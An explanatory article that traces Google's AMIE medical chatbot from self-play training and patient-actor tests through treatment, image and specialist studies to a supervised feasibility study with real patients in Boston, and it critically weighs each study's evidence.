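# Google's AMIE from simulated patients to a real clinic: the 2026 feasibility study, the tests before it and the trials after it

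## What AMIE is and how a medical chatbot is tested

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a chatbot that interviews a person about a medical complaint and then lists the conditions that might explain it. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Google Research and Google DeepMind build it together and first described it in January 2024. For more than a year they tested it only on written cases and simulated patients. Then, between April and November 2025, it interviewed patients of a primary care practice in Boston a few days before their urgent care visits, which at that clinic are appointments for new problems that are not emergencies.

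AMIE is a series of research systems from Google. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024), in *AMIE*, the post that introduced it, called it "early experimental-only work, not a product", and Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, still described it as a research system in August 2026. Google gave the first version additional training on medical questions, records and conversations. The version that Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) took into the Boston clinic, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, started out on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, with no extra medical training. It relied on detailed instructions and a program that led it through the phases of an interview. The video version uses newer Gemini models. Scores from 2024 therefore apply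 to a system that Google has since replaced, and any two AMIE studies have usually tested different systems.

### A medical interview

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has been coughing for a week. Her cough could have many causes, so a doctor starts by taking a history, an account of the illness drawn from her answers to questions. The doctor might ask whether the cough is dry or brings something up, whether she has had a fever, whether she gets breathless on the stairs, whether she smokes, and whether she has started any new tablets. Some common blood pressure drugs cause a dry cough, so the last question can reveal the cause. Each answer changes which question is worth asking next.

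The history leads to a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the complaint. If the woman has a fever and yellow phlegm, the list might be a viral chest infection, pneumonia, a flare of asthma and a side effect of her tablets. The management plan then covers tests, treatment and follow-up. In her case, someone should listen to her chest and measure her oxygen, order an X-ray if the findings point to pneumonia, and tell her when to go to the emergency room.

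A text chatbot cannot listen to a patient's chest, but it can take a history, list possible diagnoses and write a plan. Those tasks may be a large part of the work. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) cites a belief that history-taking alone yields 60–80% of diagnoses in some settings. But a chatbot can do one of these tasks well and another badly. It might never ask about a patient's tablets, then reason faultlessly from the incomplete history. It might also get the diagnosis right but recommend an expensive scan that the patient doesn't need. Some tests catch one of these failures and miss the other.

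Researchers usually score the list by its top-k accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries:

top-k accuracy = (cases with the correct diagnosis in the first k places) ÷ (all cases)

If the woman turns out to have pneumonia, the list above is a miss for top-1 and a hit for top-3. For the same lists, the score can only rise or stay level as k grows. Longer lists also have an advantage, because a chatbot that always lists ten conditions can keep gaining hits up to k = 10, while a doctor who lists four gains none from k = 5 onwards.

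The score also depends on someone deciding what the correct diagnosis was. When an actor plays the patient, whoever wrote the scenario has already decided this. For a real patient, someone has to work it out afterwards from the medical record. Brodeur and colleagues note that if a complaint clears up by itself, the record may contain nothing firmer than the doctor's first impression.

### From written cases to randomized trials

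Google DeepMind describes its medical work as a path from exam-style questions to simulated consultations and then to a real-world feasibility trial. Each stage is more realistic than the last, but also more expensive and risky. This is probably why AMIE has many studies at the earlier stages and only one completed study in which it talked to patients at a clinic.

The simplest test is to give the chatbot a written case and ask for a diagnosis or a plan. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* used 302 published case reports. In *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), AMIE worked from the test reports of real heart patients, and *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation* (Karthikesalingam and Natarajan, 2024) added 50 invented breast cancer cases. Tests like these are quick and repeatable, and they give doctors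 and the chatbot the same facts. But they don't test the interview, because somebody has already questioned the patient and written down the answers. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan acknowledged that the specialist studies also didn't examine the decisions that led to the investigations or the reading of the original scans and tracings. Journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* publish reports of unusual cases, so tests based on them leave out common complaints such as a week-old cough.

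An AI-simulated patient puts the conversation back. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, used such patients to train the first AMIE, and gave the same model four parts to play:

- The patient works from a written description of an invented person and has instructions to answer honestly.
- The doctor knows nothing about the patient in advance and may ask at most two questions at a time.
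- The moderator decides after each exchange whether the conversation has come to an end.
- The critic knows the right diagnosis and comments on the doctor's replies, so that the next attempt can be better.

Each round of training produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions, far more variety than any clinic could supply. Later teams used simulated patients to adjust their systems and rehearse consultations. Brodeur and colleagues used them to refine AMIE's instructions before the clinic study. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, gave them voices and added written descriptions of what a camera would have seen, such as a patient wincing while pressing on her abdomen. A language model then graded the conversations.

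This is a good way to compare two versions of a system or to find crude faults like repeated questions. But it provides weak evidence about patients, because the simulated patient and the simulated doctor use the same kind of model, and in the 2024 training they used the same model. If both make the same error about how pneumonia feels, the conversation will go smoothly and nobody will notice the error. The simulated patient also acts embarrassed or hurried only if someone writes that into its instructions.

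Patient actors are people trained to play a patient from a written scenario. Medicine already used them in the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), in which clinicians see a series of patient actors and examiners score the clinicians on set criteria. The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the OSCE as a practical examination with several stations, often 8 to 12, each imitating a clinical situation. Google moved the format online. In the first study, each actor played the same scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a primary care physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. The actors and specialist physicians rated both conversations.

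Later studies kept the same basic test design but changed the task. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) used scenarios that spanned several visits. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), the actors uploaded skin photographs, laboratory results and ECGs. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) added a physician who reviewed each case after the chat. Nagda and colleagues replaced typing with a video call.

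An OSCE makes for a clean comparison because the same "patient" sees both AMIE and a doctor, and the right answer is known. Mistakes also harm nobody. But the experimenters choose the conditions, and these can favor one side. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan accepted that their first study probably undervalued the human doctors, who were not used to consulting by text chat. Actors also can't reproduce everything about a real patient. Nagda and colleagues left physical signs that actors could not realistically perform out of the acted scenarios. An actor can limp, for example, but can't produce a swollen joint. Actors also don't have a real patient's fear that a cough might be cancer.

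Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients in a clinic, in what they call a "prospective, single-arm feasibility study". Prospective means that they planned the study in advance and collected data as events happened, whereas a retrospective study would have used existing records. A prospective study doesn't have to involve real patients, and Karthikesalingam and Natarajan also used the word for the test with actors.

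In a single-arm study, every participant gets the intervention, so there is no comparison group. If patients come to the doctor well prepared after a chat with AMIE, they might have been just as well prepared without it. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) likewise conclude in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study supports no quantitative claim about AMIE's efficacy compared with the clinic's usual way of working. The study did compare AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the doctors who saw the same patients, but comparing what each wrote doesn't show whether care with AMIE is better than care without it.

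A feasibility study tests whether a procedure can be carried out safely in practice, including whether patients sign up and finish the chat, and whether the transcript reaches the doctor in time. Such studies are small, so they can miss rare harms. With 100 patients, a harm that affects one person in 200 has about a 61% chance of never appearing (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61). In Boston, a physician called the "AI supervisor" also watched every chat live and could end it under one of four criteria fixed in advance, which was known as a safety stop. The study therefore tested AMIE with a doctor watching, and AMIE might do worse alone. Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal version in October 2026 in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Live Well News, in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), pointed out that the study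 had no comparison group, took place at a single hospital and was funded by Google's parent company.

A randomized trial supplies the comparison group. It assigns the intervention by chance, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck, and a large enough difference in their outcomes is good evidence that the intervention caused it. But studies randomize different things. The first OSCE randomized the order of the two conversations. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* randomized whether cardiologists had AMIE's help while they worked through real patients' records, without the patients present. Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a randomized study of a separate system, in which each of 13,917 participants talked to one of several experimental chatbots. Comparing chatbots can show which of them does best, but not whether patients are better off with a chatbot than with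 usual care.

That requires random assignment to either the chatbot or usual care. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced such a trial in February 2026, with the US healthcare provider Included Health and subject to approval by an ethics board. In June, Google wrote that it had launched the study. The system being tested draws on AMIE and two other Google projects, one on personal health data and one on finding health information, so the results will apply only partly to AMIE. The trial will also test specific software in a specific service, so if Google replaces the underlying model again, someone will have to judge how much of the result still applies.

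### The studies by date

The table lists the studies by the date of their first publication or announcement, except that the trial with Included Health comes last.

| Date | What AMIE did | Kind of test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (preprint); April 2025 (*Nature*) | Diagnostic interviews by text chat | Patient actors | Tu and colleagues |
| By January 2024 (preprint); April 2025 (*Nature*) | Diagnosis from published case reports | Written cases | *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* |
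| October 2024 (preprint) | Cardiology assessments from real patients' test reports | Written cases | *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* |
| December 2024 (Google's summary) | Treatment plans for invented breast cancer cases | Written cases | Karthikesalingam and Natarajan |
| March 2025 (preprint); June 2026 (*Nature*) | Treatment decisions over several visits | Patient actors | *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* |
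| May 2025 (preprint); May 2026 (*Nature Medicine*) | Interviews with images and documents | Patient actors | *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* |
| July 2025 (preprint) | Interviews with a physician's review afterwards | Patient actors | *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* |
| February 2026 (*Nature Medicine*) | Help for cardiologists assessing real records | Randomized trial on written cases | *A large language model for complex cardiology care* |
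| March 2026 (preprint); October 2026 (*The Lancet*) | Interviews before urgent care visits in Boston | Real patients under live supervision | Brodeur and colleagues |
| August 2026 (preprint) | Consultations by video call | Patient actors | Nagda and colleagues |
| February 2026 (announced); launched by June 2026 | Virtual care across the United States, by a system that draws partly on AMIE | Randomized trial with real patients | Schaekermann and Chen |

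## The first text-chat test with patient actors, 2024 to 2025

Google posted the first AMIE preprint in January 2024. Language models already did well on medical exam questions, but earlier work had not rigorously examined whether they could also question a patient. To find out, Tu and colleagues trained a model and compared it with 20 primary care doctors in typed conversations. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2025, after two referees had asked for more evidence.

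### How AMIE learned to interview patients

AMIE began as PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google language model. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The first round of fine-tuning used exam questions, long answers to health questions, summaries of intensive care notes and 89,027 transcripts of real doctor-patient conversations in US clinics.

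The transcripts had two shortcomings. They covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit, and people in a clinic interrupt each other, use slang and leave things unsaid. So the team had AMIE produce further conversations by talking to itself, a method called self-play. Programs that play the board game Go had improved in a similar way, by playing against themselves. But a game of Go has a clear winner and a consultation doesn't, so the team needed another way to tell good conversations from bad ones. Tu and colleagues describe a cycle that uses the patient, doctor, moderator and critic introduced above:

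1. For each condition, a search engine fetched 60 passages on who gets it, what the symptoms are and how doctors treat it. PaLM 2 removed the irrelevant ones, and AMIE wrote descriptions of invented patients that fitted the rest.
2. AMIE played out a consultation between the doctor and the invented patient.
3. The critic suggested improvements, and the doctor started again with the same patient. The team repeated this step twice.
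4. The team discarded conversations in which the doctor had missed the diagnosis, and fine-tuned AMIE on the others. The new version then played all the parts in the next cycle.

One published example involves a 55-year-old data entry clerk with carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve in the wrist. After the first conversation, the critic suggested reassuring her early on and supplied a sentence for doing so. The doctor used that sentence word for word in the second conversation. It then asked which of her fingers were weak, although she hadn't yet mentioned any weakness, because it still had access to the first conversation. The simulated patient had made up the weakness, which wasn't in the patient description. Tu and colleagues also point out a medical fault that the critic missed, which was that the main advice should have been to see a physician in person.

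The critic's feedback seemed to help on average. The team compared 1,142 conversations before and after a round of criticism, and the later ones scored higher on all four criteria, which included empathy and addressing the patient's concerns. AMIE scored the conversations itself, though its preferences matched those of specialist physicians about as well as the specialists' matched each other's. The team tested only the finished system with actors, so the test can't show how much of AMIE's performance came from self-play.

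AMIE also worked through three steps before each reply, each a separate run of the model. It first summarized what it knew about the patient, listed provisional diagnoses and noted what information was missing. It then drafted a reply, usually with further questions, and added a recommendation such as going to the emergency room if the case seemed urgent. Finally, it checked the draft for factual errors, repetition and lack of empathy. The patient saw only the final message. Suppose the woman with the cough from the previous section says she has no fever. AMIE might move pneumonia down its list, note that it hasn't asked about her tablets, and ask about them next.

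### How the test worked

The team recruited 20 primary care physicians and 20 patient actors, half of each group in Canada and half in India. The physicians had a median of seven years' experience after residency. The scenarios covered six areas of medicine, including heart, lung and nervous system complaints, but not pediatrics or psychiatry.

Each chat lasted up to 20 minutes. The team told AMIE and the doctors not to reveal whether they were human, and delayed AMIE's replies so that its speed wouldn't give it away. After the chat, AMIE or the doctor filled in a questionnaire with 3 to 10 ranked diagnoses and a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up. The actors then rated the conversation. Specialists in the relevant field, who had the answer key, read both transcripts and both questionnaires in random order.

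The specialists' form had 32 "axes" and the actors' had 26. An axis is a single item, such as whether the doctor showed empathy or took a good family history. The team took most items from existing material for judging human doctors, including a British patient questionnaire and the marking scheme of a British medical exam.

The preprint and the *Nature* paper differ as follows:

| | Preprint, January 2024 | *Nature*, April 2025 |
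|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 149 | 159 |
| Specialist raters | 23 | 33 |
| Specialists who rated each case | 1 | 3 |
| Axes on which specialists rated AMIE higher | 28 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| Axes on which actors rated AMIE higher | 24 of 26 | 25 of 26 |

### One patient, two chats

Fourteen of the scenarios came from that same British exam. Its sample cases are public, in the Royal Colleges of Physicians of the United Kingdom's *PACES Station 2* (2015). Each script lists what the actor should volunteer and what to mention only if the doctor asks. Daniel Steele, a 63-year-old patient in one case, volunteers that he has been coughing up blood for four weeks. He mentions his two-year cough and childhood pneumonia only if asked. He also fears he has lung cancer and has four questions for the doctor. A separate sheet for examiners lists the probable diagnosis, bronchiectasis (damaged, widened airways),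 and two plausible alternatives.

In one scenario, Patricia Wilson, aged 45, has chest pain. The answer key lists angina or a form of heart attack as the probable diagnosis, with gallbladder disease and indigestion as alternatives. Tu and colleagues published both of her chats.

The doctor asked short, wide-ranging questions and learned that the pain had started while the patient was walking and had eased with rest, that she had felt sick, and that her left arm had felt heavy. She smoked, and her father had had a heart attack in his fifties. The doctor also asked about existing medical conditions, but the actor replied with the patient's age and her vitamin pills. The chat ended abruptly. The doctor wrote that the problem needed to "be escalated" and that the patient should go to the emergency room "should your pain recur".

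AMIE asked fewer questions. It learned about the arm, the smoking and the father, and when it asked about medical history, the actor mentioned gallstones, which she had not told the doctor about. But it never asked what set off the pain, so it didn't find out about the walking. It then explained angina and acid reflux in plain words, urged her to be evaluated in person immediately, and told her to expect a heart tracing and blood tests.

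The doctor's list had five entries and began with acute coronary syndrome, a term that covers both unstable angina and heart attacks. AMIE's had ten and began with unstable angina. The supplement gives no ratings for this case, but by the answer key both lists appear to have a correct diagnosis in first place. The doctor even ranked gallbladder disease higher, in third place against AMIE's eighth. The advice differed much more. The doctor's last message could lead a woman who may have had a heart attack two hours earlier to wait at home for more pain. A specialist comparing the two chats would probably prefer AMIE's explanation and plan, even though the doctor took a better history of the pain itself.

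The team used the majority vote of the three specialists to decide whether a diagnosis matched the key, and the median of their ratings to score quality. It then pooled these results across all 159 scenarios.

### What the test found

AMIE's lists were more accurate than the doctors' at every length from one entry to ten. Tu and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves and report a P value for each gap. For the first entry alone, the P value was 0.0017, so if AMIE and the doctors were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 17 times in 10,000. For lists of two or more entries, the P values were 0.0003 or lower.

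The doctors listed 5.36 conditions on average, which puts them at a disadvantage when longer lists are compared. In reply to a referee, the team shortened each of AMIE's lists to the length of the doctor's list for the same case, and AMIE still led throughout. The main analysis counted a diagnosis as correct if it was closely related to the one in the answer key and might have helped to find it, but AMIE also led when only exact matches counted.

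The answer keys are less certain than the term "ground truth" suggests. In one case from the Royal Colleges of Physicians of the United Kingdom, a woman with abnormal liver tests drinks two large gins every evening and at least half a bottle of wine at weekends. The key gives *non-alcoholic* fatty liver disease as the probable diagnosis and alcoholic liver disease only as an alternative. A doctor who put alcoholic liver disease first would have a good argument but might still be marked wrong. AMIE also led when the team scored the lists against all the diagnoses that each key accepts, so doubtful keys probably don't explain the overall result.

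AMIE's advantage seems to have come from interpreting patients' answers, not from asking better questions. When the team gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' chats, its lists of possible diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own interviews, and both were more accurate than the doctors' lists. Another Google model, Med-PaLM 2, graded the lists for this comparison, and its judgments of which diagnoses were correct matched the specialists' only moderately well. Still, the finding matters for clinics that want a chatbot to take histories before a visit. In this test, AMIE took histories about as well as a doctor. Its advantage was in diagnosis, which the clinic's doctor would do anyway.

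Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of their 32 axes. The exceptions were whether it correctly judged the need for a video or in-person visit, and whether it avoided confabulation, meaning false statements or references to things the patient never said. Actors rated it higher on 25 of 26 axes, and the exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied to few chats. Tu and colleagues call AMIE "non-inferior" on the remaining axes. That is too strong, because they tested only for differences, and failing to find one doesn't show that AMIE was as good as the doctors. The study therefore doesn't establish that AMIE is no worse than doctors at avoiding confabulation, which would be an important claim.

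The count of 30 also overstates the evidence, because many axes overlap. Five of them cover whether the explanation the patient received was accurate, clear, structured, comprehensive and professional. A long, well-organized message can get the higher rating on most of these at once, and AMIE wrote considerably more than the doctors. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the length of AMIE's replies may have contributed to its ratings for empathy, since a longer message can suggest that the writer took more time over it.

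### The companion study of published hospital cases

A second team at Google tested AMIE on diagnosis without any conversation. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, which *Nature* published alongside the chat study, 20 clinicians worked through the 302 case reports mentioned above. Two clinicians read each case, and each first wrote a list of diagnoses unaided. One of them, chosen at random, then revised their list with search engines and standard medical references. The other did the same but also had AMIE.

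AMIE alone listed the correct diagnosis among its top ten in 59.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for unaided clinicians. Clinicians reached 44.4% with search alone and 51.7% with AMIE's help, a difference of about seven percentage points. Clinicians with AMIE's help still did worse than AMIE alone, so they must have left out some correct diagnoses that it could have supplied.

The clinicians could not see the patients or order tests, so the study compared only how AMIE and the clinicians interpreted the same written facts. Its results fit the finding from the chats that AMIE is good at turning a set of facts into a list of possible diagnoses.

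### What the *Nature* referees objected to

*Nature* published the referees' comments and the team's answers in a *Peer Review File*. One referee, the MIT computer scientist Peter Szolovits, signed his review. The other was anonymous and wrote mostly about primary care. Both admired the work and eventually recommended publication, but the team changed the paper in response to their criticisms.

Szolovits doubted that typing in turns would be a natural way for patients to communicate, except in very limited circumstances. Remote consultations usually use speech and often video, so the doctor can hear distress and look at a rash. The team answered that text had made a randomized, blinded comparison possible and was the most natural medium for a language model. The second reason is also a concession that the medium suited AMIE better than the doctors. The doctors had two practice sessions, while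 AMIE's whole training had prepared it for online chat. The team accepted in the *Nature* paper that doctors might have done better with proper training in the format.

The text-chat format seriously weakens the ratings for empathy and communication as evidence, because doctors normally convey much of their warmth through voice and expression. It is a weaker explanation for the gap in diagnosis. If typing had stopped the doctors from getting the facts, AMIE should have struggled when it worked from their transcripts, but it didn't. The doctors may also have been less used to writing out long lists of diagnoses, but the results for shortened lists suggest that this wasn't the main cause.

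The blinding was imperfect too. Szolovits suggested asking the actors to guess whether they had been talking to a doctor or to AMIE. The team replied that this was outside the study's scope and that it expected that actors "often would have been able to distinguish" the two. An actor's opinion of chatbots could therefore have raised or lowered the ratings.

**Short simulated conversations.** AMIE's self-play conversations averaged about 21 turns, while the transcripts from real clinics averaged about 150. Szolovits worried that such concise examples might mislead the model. The team replied that the simulations imitated text chat, and that the doctors' chats with actors also averaged 20 turns. That is a fair defense of the training for this test, but it also means that AMIE practiced on conversations much like the ones it was tested on, so its scores may not carry over to people who ramble.

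The anonymous referee also pointed out that real patients, unlike the actors, may have trouble reading and writing messages and don't always answer in an order that makes medical sense. The team responded with a new simulation in which a language model played the patient in every scenario with seven different personalities. AMIE did about as well with chatty patients and worriers as with normal ones. Its accuracy fell moderately with patients who exaggerated, took offense easily or were rude, and it fell most with those who had poor English.

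At first the team put these results only in its reply to the referee, where it described AMIE's performance as robust except when patients had poor English. The referee required the team to publish them as a condition of acceptance, because they were relevant to who would benefit from such a system. The published paper states that AMIE has "significant difficulty" with patients who have low English literacy. The evidence comes from simulated patients and automatic marking, so it doesn't show how large the problem would be in a clinic.

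The same referee thought it biased to have specialists judge generalists, because specialists see patients who are much more likely to be seriously ill. The team replied that specialists would be the strictest judges and had applied the same standard to AMIE and the generalists. Using the same standard doesn't fully answer the objection, because it would still favor AMIE if specialists value long lists of possible diagnoses and thorough testing more than family doctors do, and AMIE supplies more of both.

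The referee also called the lack of information about the raters and their reliability a major weakness. In the preprint, one specialist had rated each case, so the team collected more ratings until three specialists had rated each one. It then reported substantial or better agreement on 31 of the 32 axes. Agreement here meant that raters gave the same answer on whether AMIE was at least as good as the doctor, with ties counting in AMIE's favor. Raters can easily agree on that when it is true of most cases, and they may still disagree about how much better AMIE was.

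The referee considered the shortage of healthy patients the test's greatest limitation. The patient had a disease in 146 of the original 149 scenarios, but the referee estimated that "well over 80%" of primary care work on new symptoms consists of ruling disease out. A chatbot that has learned to find a diagnosis for everyone could persuade healthy people that they are sick and send them for needless tests. The team commissioned ten more scenarios, mostly about patients with no new illness of concern, such as someone whose constipation had already cleared up. AMIE again tended to do better than the doctors, but ten cases were too few for a statistically significant result. The *Nature* paper lists the shortage of healthy patients as an important limitation. It directly affects the accuracy scores, because a system that always suspects disease is penalized very little when almost every patient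 is ill.

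## Later simulated tests of treatment, images, specialist care and video

In the first test with actors, each case was a single typed chat, with no follow-up visits and no way for patients to share images. Google has since tested AMIE on treatment over several visits, on photographs and documents, on specialist cases and on video calls. It kept using actors after the clinic study in Boston ended.

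### Treatment over three visits

Suppose the woman with the cough turns out to have pneumonia. Her doctor has to choose an antibiotic, the dose and how long she should take it, and decide when to see her again. If she still has a fever on the third day, the drug or the diagnosis may be wrong, or she may not have taken the tablets. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* calls this kind of thinking "management reasoning". It is harder to grade than diagnosis because two good doctors with the same facts may choose differently. The first AMIE could also be vague about treatment and might write only "prescribe an antibiotic".

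The new version divided the work between two agents, meaning language models with separate instructions and jobs. A dialogue agent chatted with the patient and answered within a few seconds. It kept a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan, and carried all three from one visit to the next. A slower reasoning agent wrote the plan:

1. It wrote up to five search queries and used them to choose from 627 clinical guidelines, which are documents that advise doctors on how to investigate and treat a condition. The full collection was too long for the model to read at once, so it took about six guidelines per patient.
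2. While the search ran, it drafted four plans.
3. It read the chosen guidelines in full, merged the drafts into one plan and cited guidelines for individual steps.

The whole cycle takes about 80 seconds, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. The dialogue agent could therefore be using a plan that was a few messages out of date. When a referee raised this, the team replied that the plan stayed the same after most messages and that AMIE wrote a final plan from the complete conversation.

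One published plan is for an invented patient called Gurmeet, who has headaches, sweating and high blood pressure. Together these suggest pheochromocytoma, a rare tumor that usually grows in an adrenal gland and releases stress hormones. AMIE proposed measuring his blood pressure in both arms, testing his blood and urine for traces of the hormones, scanning his abdomen if those tests were positive, and seeing him again in one to two weeks. It left out genetic testing and didn't explicitly consider whether his blood pressure was already an emergency. The team noted both omissions in the caption after a referee pointed them out. The referee also called the case "contrived" because the disease rarely presents so obviously.

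Clinicians in Canada and India wrote 100 scenarios for the test, covering 50 conditions from asthma to early Parkinson's disease. Each condition had two scenarios, and in one of them the patient gave inconsistent information, had several diseases, or both. For each scenario, an actor had three text-chat visits with AMIE and three with one of 21 primary care physicians. The visits were usually a day or two apart, even when the scenario set them weeks apart. The physicians could search the same guidelines as AMIE, take notes and reread the earlier chats. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had written them.

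In the preprint of March 2025, one specialist rated each case. The team later collected ratings from three specialists per case for *Nature*, which published the study in June 2026. These are some of the revised scores from the peer review file of *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, with AMIE's first and the doctors' second:

| Share of plans with a favorable rating | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
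|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overall | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Recommends appropriate treatments | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| States treatments precisely enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |
| Treatments follow the guidelines | 91% / 78% | 93% / 75% | 97% / 79% |
| Avoids inappropriate tests | 91% / 82% | 91% / 86% | 88% / 90% |
| Free of significant error | 96% / 90% | 96% / 91% | 98% / 89% |

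The full list has 15 items, so there were 45 comparisons over the three visits. AMIE scored significantly higher in 26, and the doctors in none. Schaekermann (2026) wrote in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* that AMIE "matched clinicians in overall management reasoning", a more modest claim than the revised scores support.

The preprint wrongly reported a highly significant difference between 100% and 98% for follow-up advice, although a difference of two cases in 100 is too small for that. When a referee asked how the team had calculated it, the team found a software error that had affected five of the 45 tests. In the corrected analysis, the difference is not significant.

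AMIE and the doctors differed most in how precisely they stated treatments, and this difference may matter least in a clinic. The doctors typed their plans as free text, but in a real clinic they would use an ordering system that fills in standard doses and so supplies many of the missing details. The guideline scores also favored AMIE somewhat, since the guidelines came from the UK and the doctors worked in Canada and India. Neither point easily explains why specialists so often found the doctors' choice of treatments inappropriate or incomplete.

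Another possible explanation is that some of the doctors did poor work. One referee, a physician, read two sample cases in full and found the doctor's behavior in the first "highly questionable". In a rheumatoid arthritis case, the doctor jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. Two cases are too few to judge 21 doctors by, but a weak comparison group would make AMIE look better on every item in the table. The same referee tried AMIE and found it slow. It asked many questions, like a medical student who doesn't yet know which ones matter.

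### Errors in AMIE's reasoning

The reasoning agent wrote out its analysis, called a reasoning trace, before it wrote the plan. A reader can use the trace to check how the model reached its answer. One published trace concerned a patient with depression who was taking escitalopram, a common antidepressant. It included an instruction to teach the patient the emergency symptoms of heart attack and stroke, which were irrelevant to the case. The advice didn't appear in the final plan, and the team described it as a latent error.

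The referee who had noticed it was not reassured, and argued that if a model can reason wrongly and still reach a good plan, it will sometimes reason wrongly and reach a bad one. The referee asked how often such errors happened and, after a further revision, still considered the problem unresolved. Another referee thought that nobody can yet remove all reasoning errors from language models, and that stating the limitation clearly was enough. The dispute ended when the team agreed to release all 120 scenarios, including 20 used only for development, along with AMIE's responses.

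Specialists found a significant error in two to four of AMIE's 100 plans at each visit, and in nine to eleven of the doctors'. The cases all had a clear reference answer, so these figures can't show how often faulty reasoning would harm patients whose problems are without such clear answers.

### How much of the result came from AMIE's design

A third referee asked whether the special training and the two agents were responsible for the result, or whether the newer language model was. This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, while the first had used PaLM 2. To find out, the team repeated all 100 scenarios with AI-simulated patients and had a language model grade the visits. The supplement gives results for 12 combinations of model and design, and three of them show the main pattern:

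| System | Plan appropriate | Probable diagnosis found | Family history taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash with a simple prompt | 77.7% | 87.7% | 64.3% |
| AMIE as tested with actors | 72.3% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt | 95.0% | 96.0% | 95.0% |

AMIE took a much better family history than the plain model it was based on and made somewhat better diagnoses, but its plans were slightly worse. The extra training seems to have made the plans worse, because the plain 2024 model with the same two agents scored 79.0% for its plans. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no medical training and no agents, beat AMIE on all three measures.

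The newer model's lead may be overstated, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also played the patients and graded the visits, and language models tend to favor text like their own. In a separate check, a Gemini model preferred AI-written plans to the clinicians' reference plans at least 75% of the time on average. The grading also did not cover the use of guidelines, which was the reasoning agent's specialty. Still, the gap of more than 20 points in plan quality is large, and the referee asked whether newer general models had already made AMIE unnecessary.

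The team also tested AMIE on a drug quiz. They wrote 600 multiple-choice questions from US and UK drug references, and pharmacists revised them. On the harder questions, AMIE scored 57.9% when it could look up the references, and primary care physicians scored 47.8% when they could consult the relevant drug label. On the easier questions, AMIE scored 73.8% and the physicians scored 67.4%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The team later gave the US half of the quiz to newer models. GPT-5, a general model from OpenAI, and a version of AMIE rebuilt on Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 76.3% with access to the labels.

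The scores against doctors are therefore out of date as a measure of what AMIE can do now. The test is still useful because it showed how to examine treatment decisions over time, which a single chat can't do. According to the team, it had several of the same limits as the first test. The cases had definite answers, the patients were actors who typed, and nobody had to search through an old medical record. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* concludes that AMIE was not ready for clinical care and that feasibility studies with real patients had to come next.

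### Photographs, heart tracings and documents

The first AMIE could only read what a patient typed. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested a version that also let actors upload images and documents during the chat. The test used 105 scenarios, 20 actors and 19 primary care physicians. Eighteen specialists rated the results.

AMIE kept a running list of missing information and requested an image when one might provide it. In one published chat, it suspected scabies, an itchy skin infestation caused by mites, and became more confident after examining photographs it had requested from the patient. Specialists rated AMIE above the doctors on seven of nine items about handling images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other items.

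This removed one handicap of text chat, but only for things a patient can photograph or already has on file. The patient still has to describe everything else in writing. Nagda and colleagues point out that still images miss what a doctor sees and hears in a live conversation, such as how someone breathes or moves.

### Heart disease, breast cancer and eye disease

The first test compared AMIE with primary care physicians on fairly general complaints. Three further studies tested whether it could help with specialist cases. AMIE received no extra training in the specialty; it drafted an answer, searched the web, criticized its draft and revised it. All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are also out of date.

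The cardiology study used the written test reports of 204 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. AMIE and three general cardiologists each assessed the cases, and two experts from a specialist center at Stanford rated the assessments. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan reported that the experts preferred AMIE's assessments on five of ten criteria and found no clear difference on the rest. After a two-month break, the cardiologists revised their assessments while looking at AMIE's. The revised versions were better than the originals in 63.7% of cases and worse in 3.4%.

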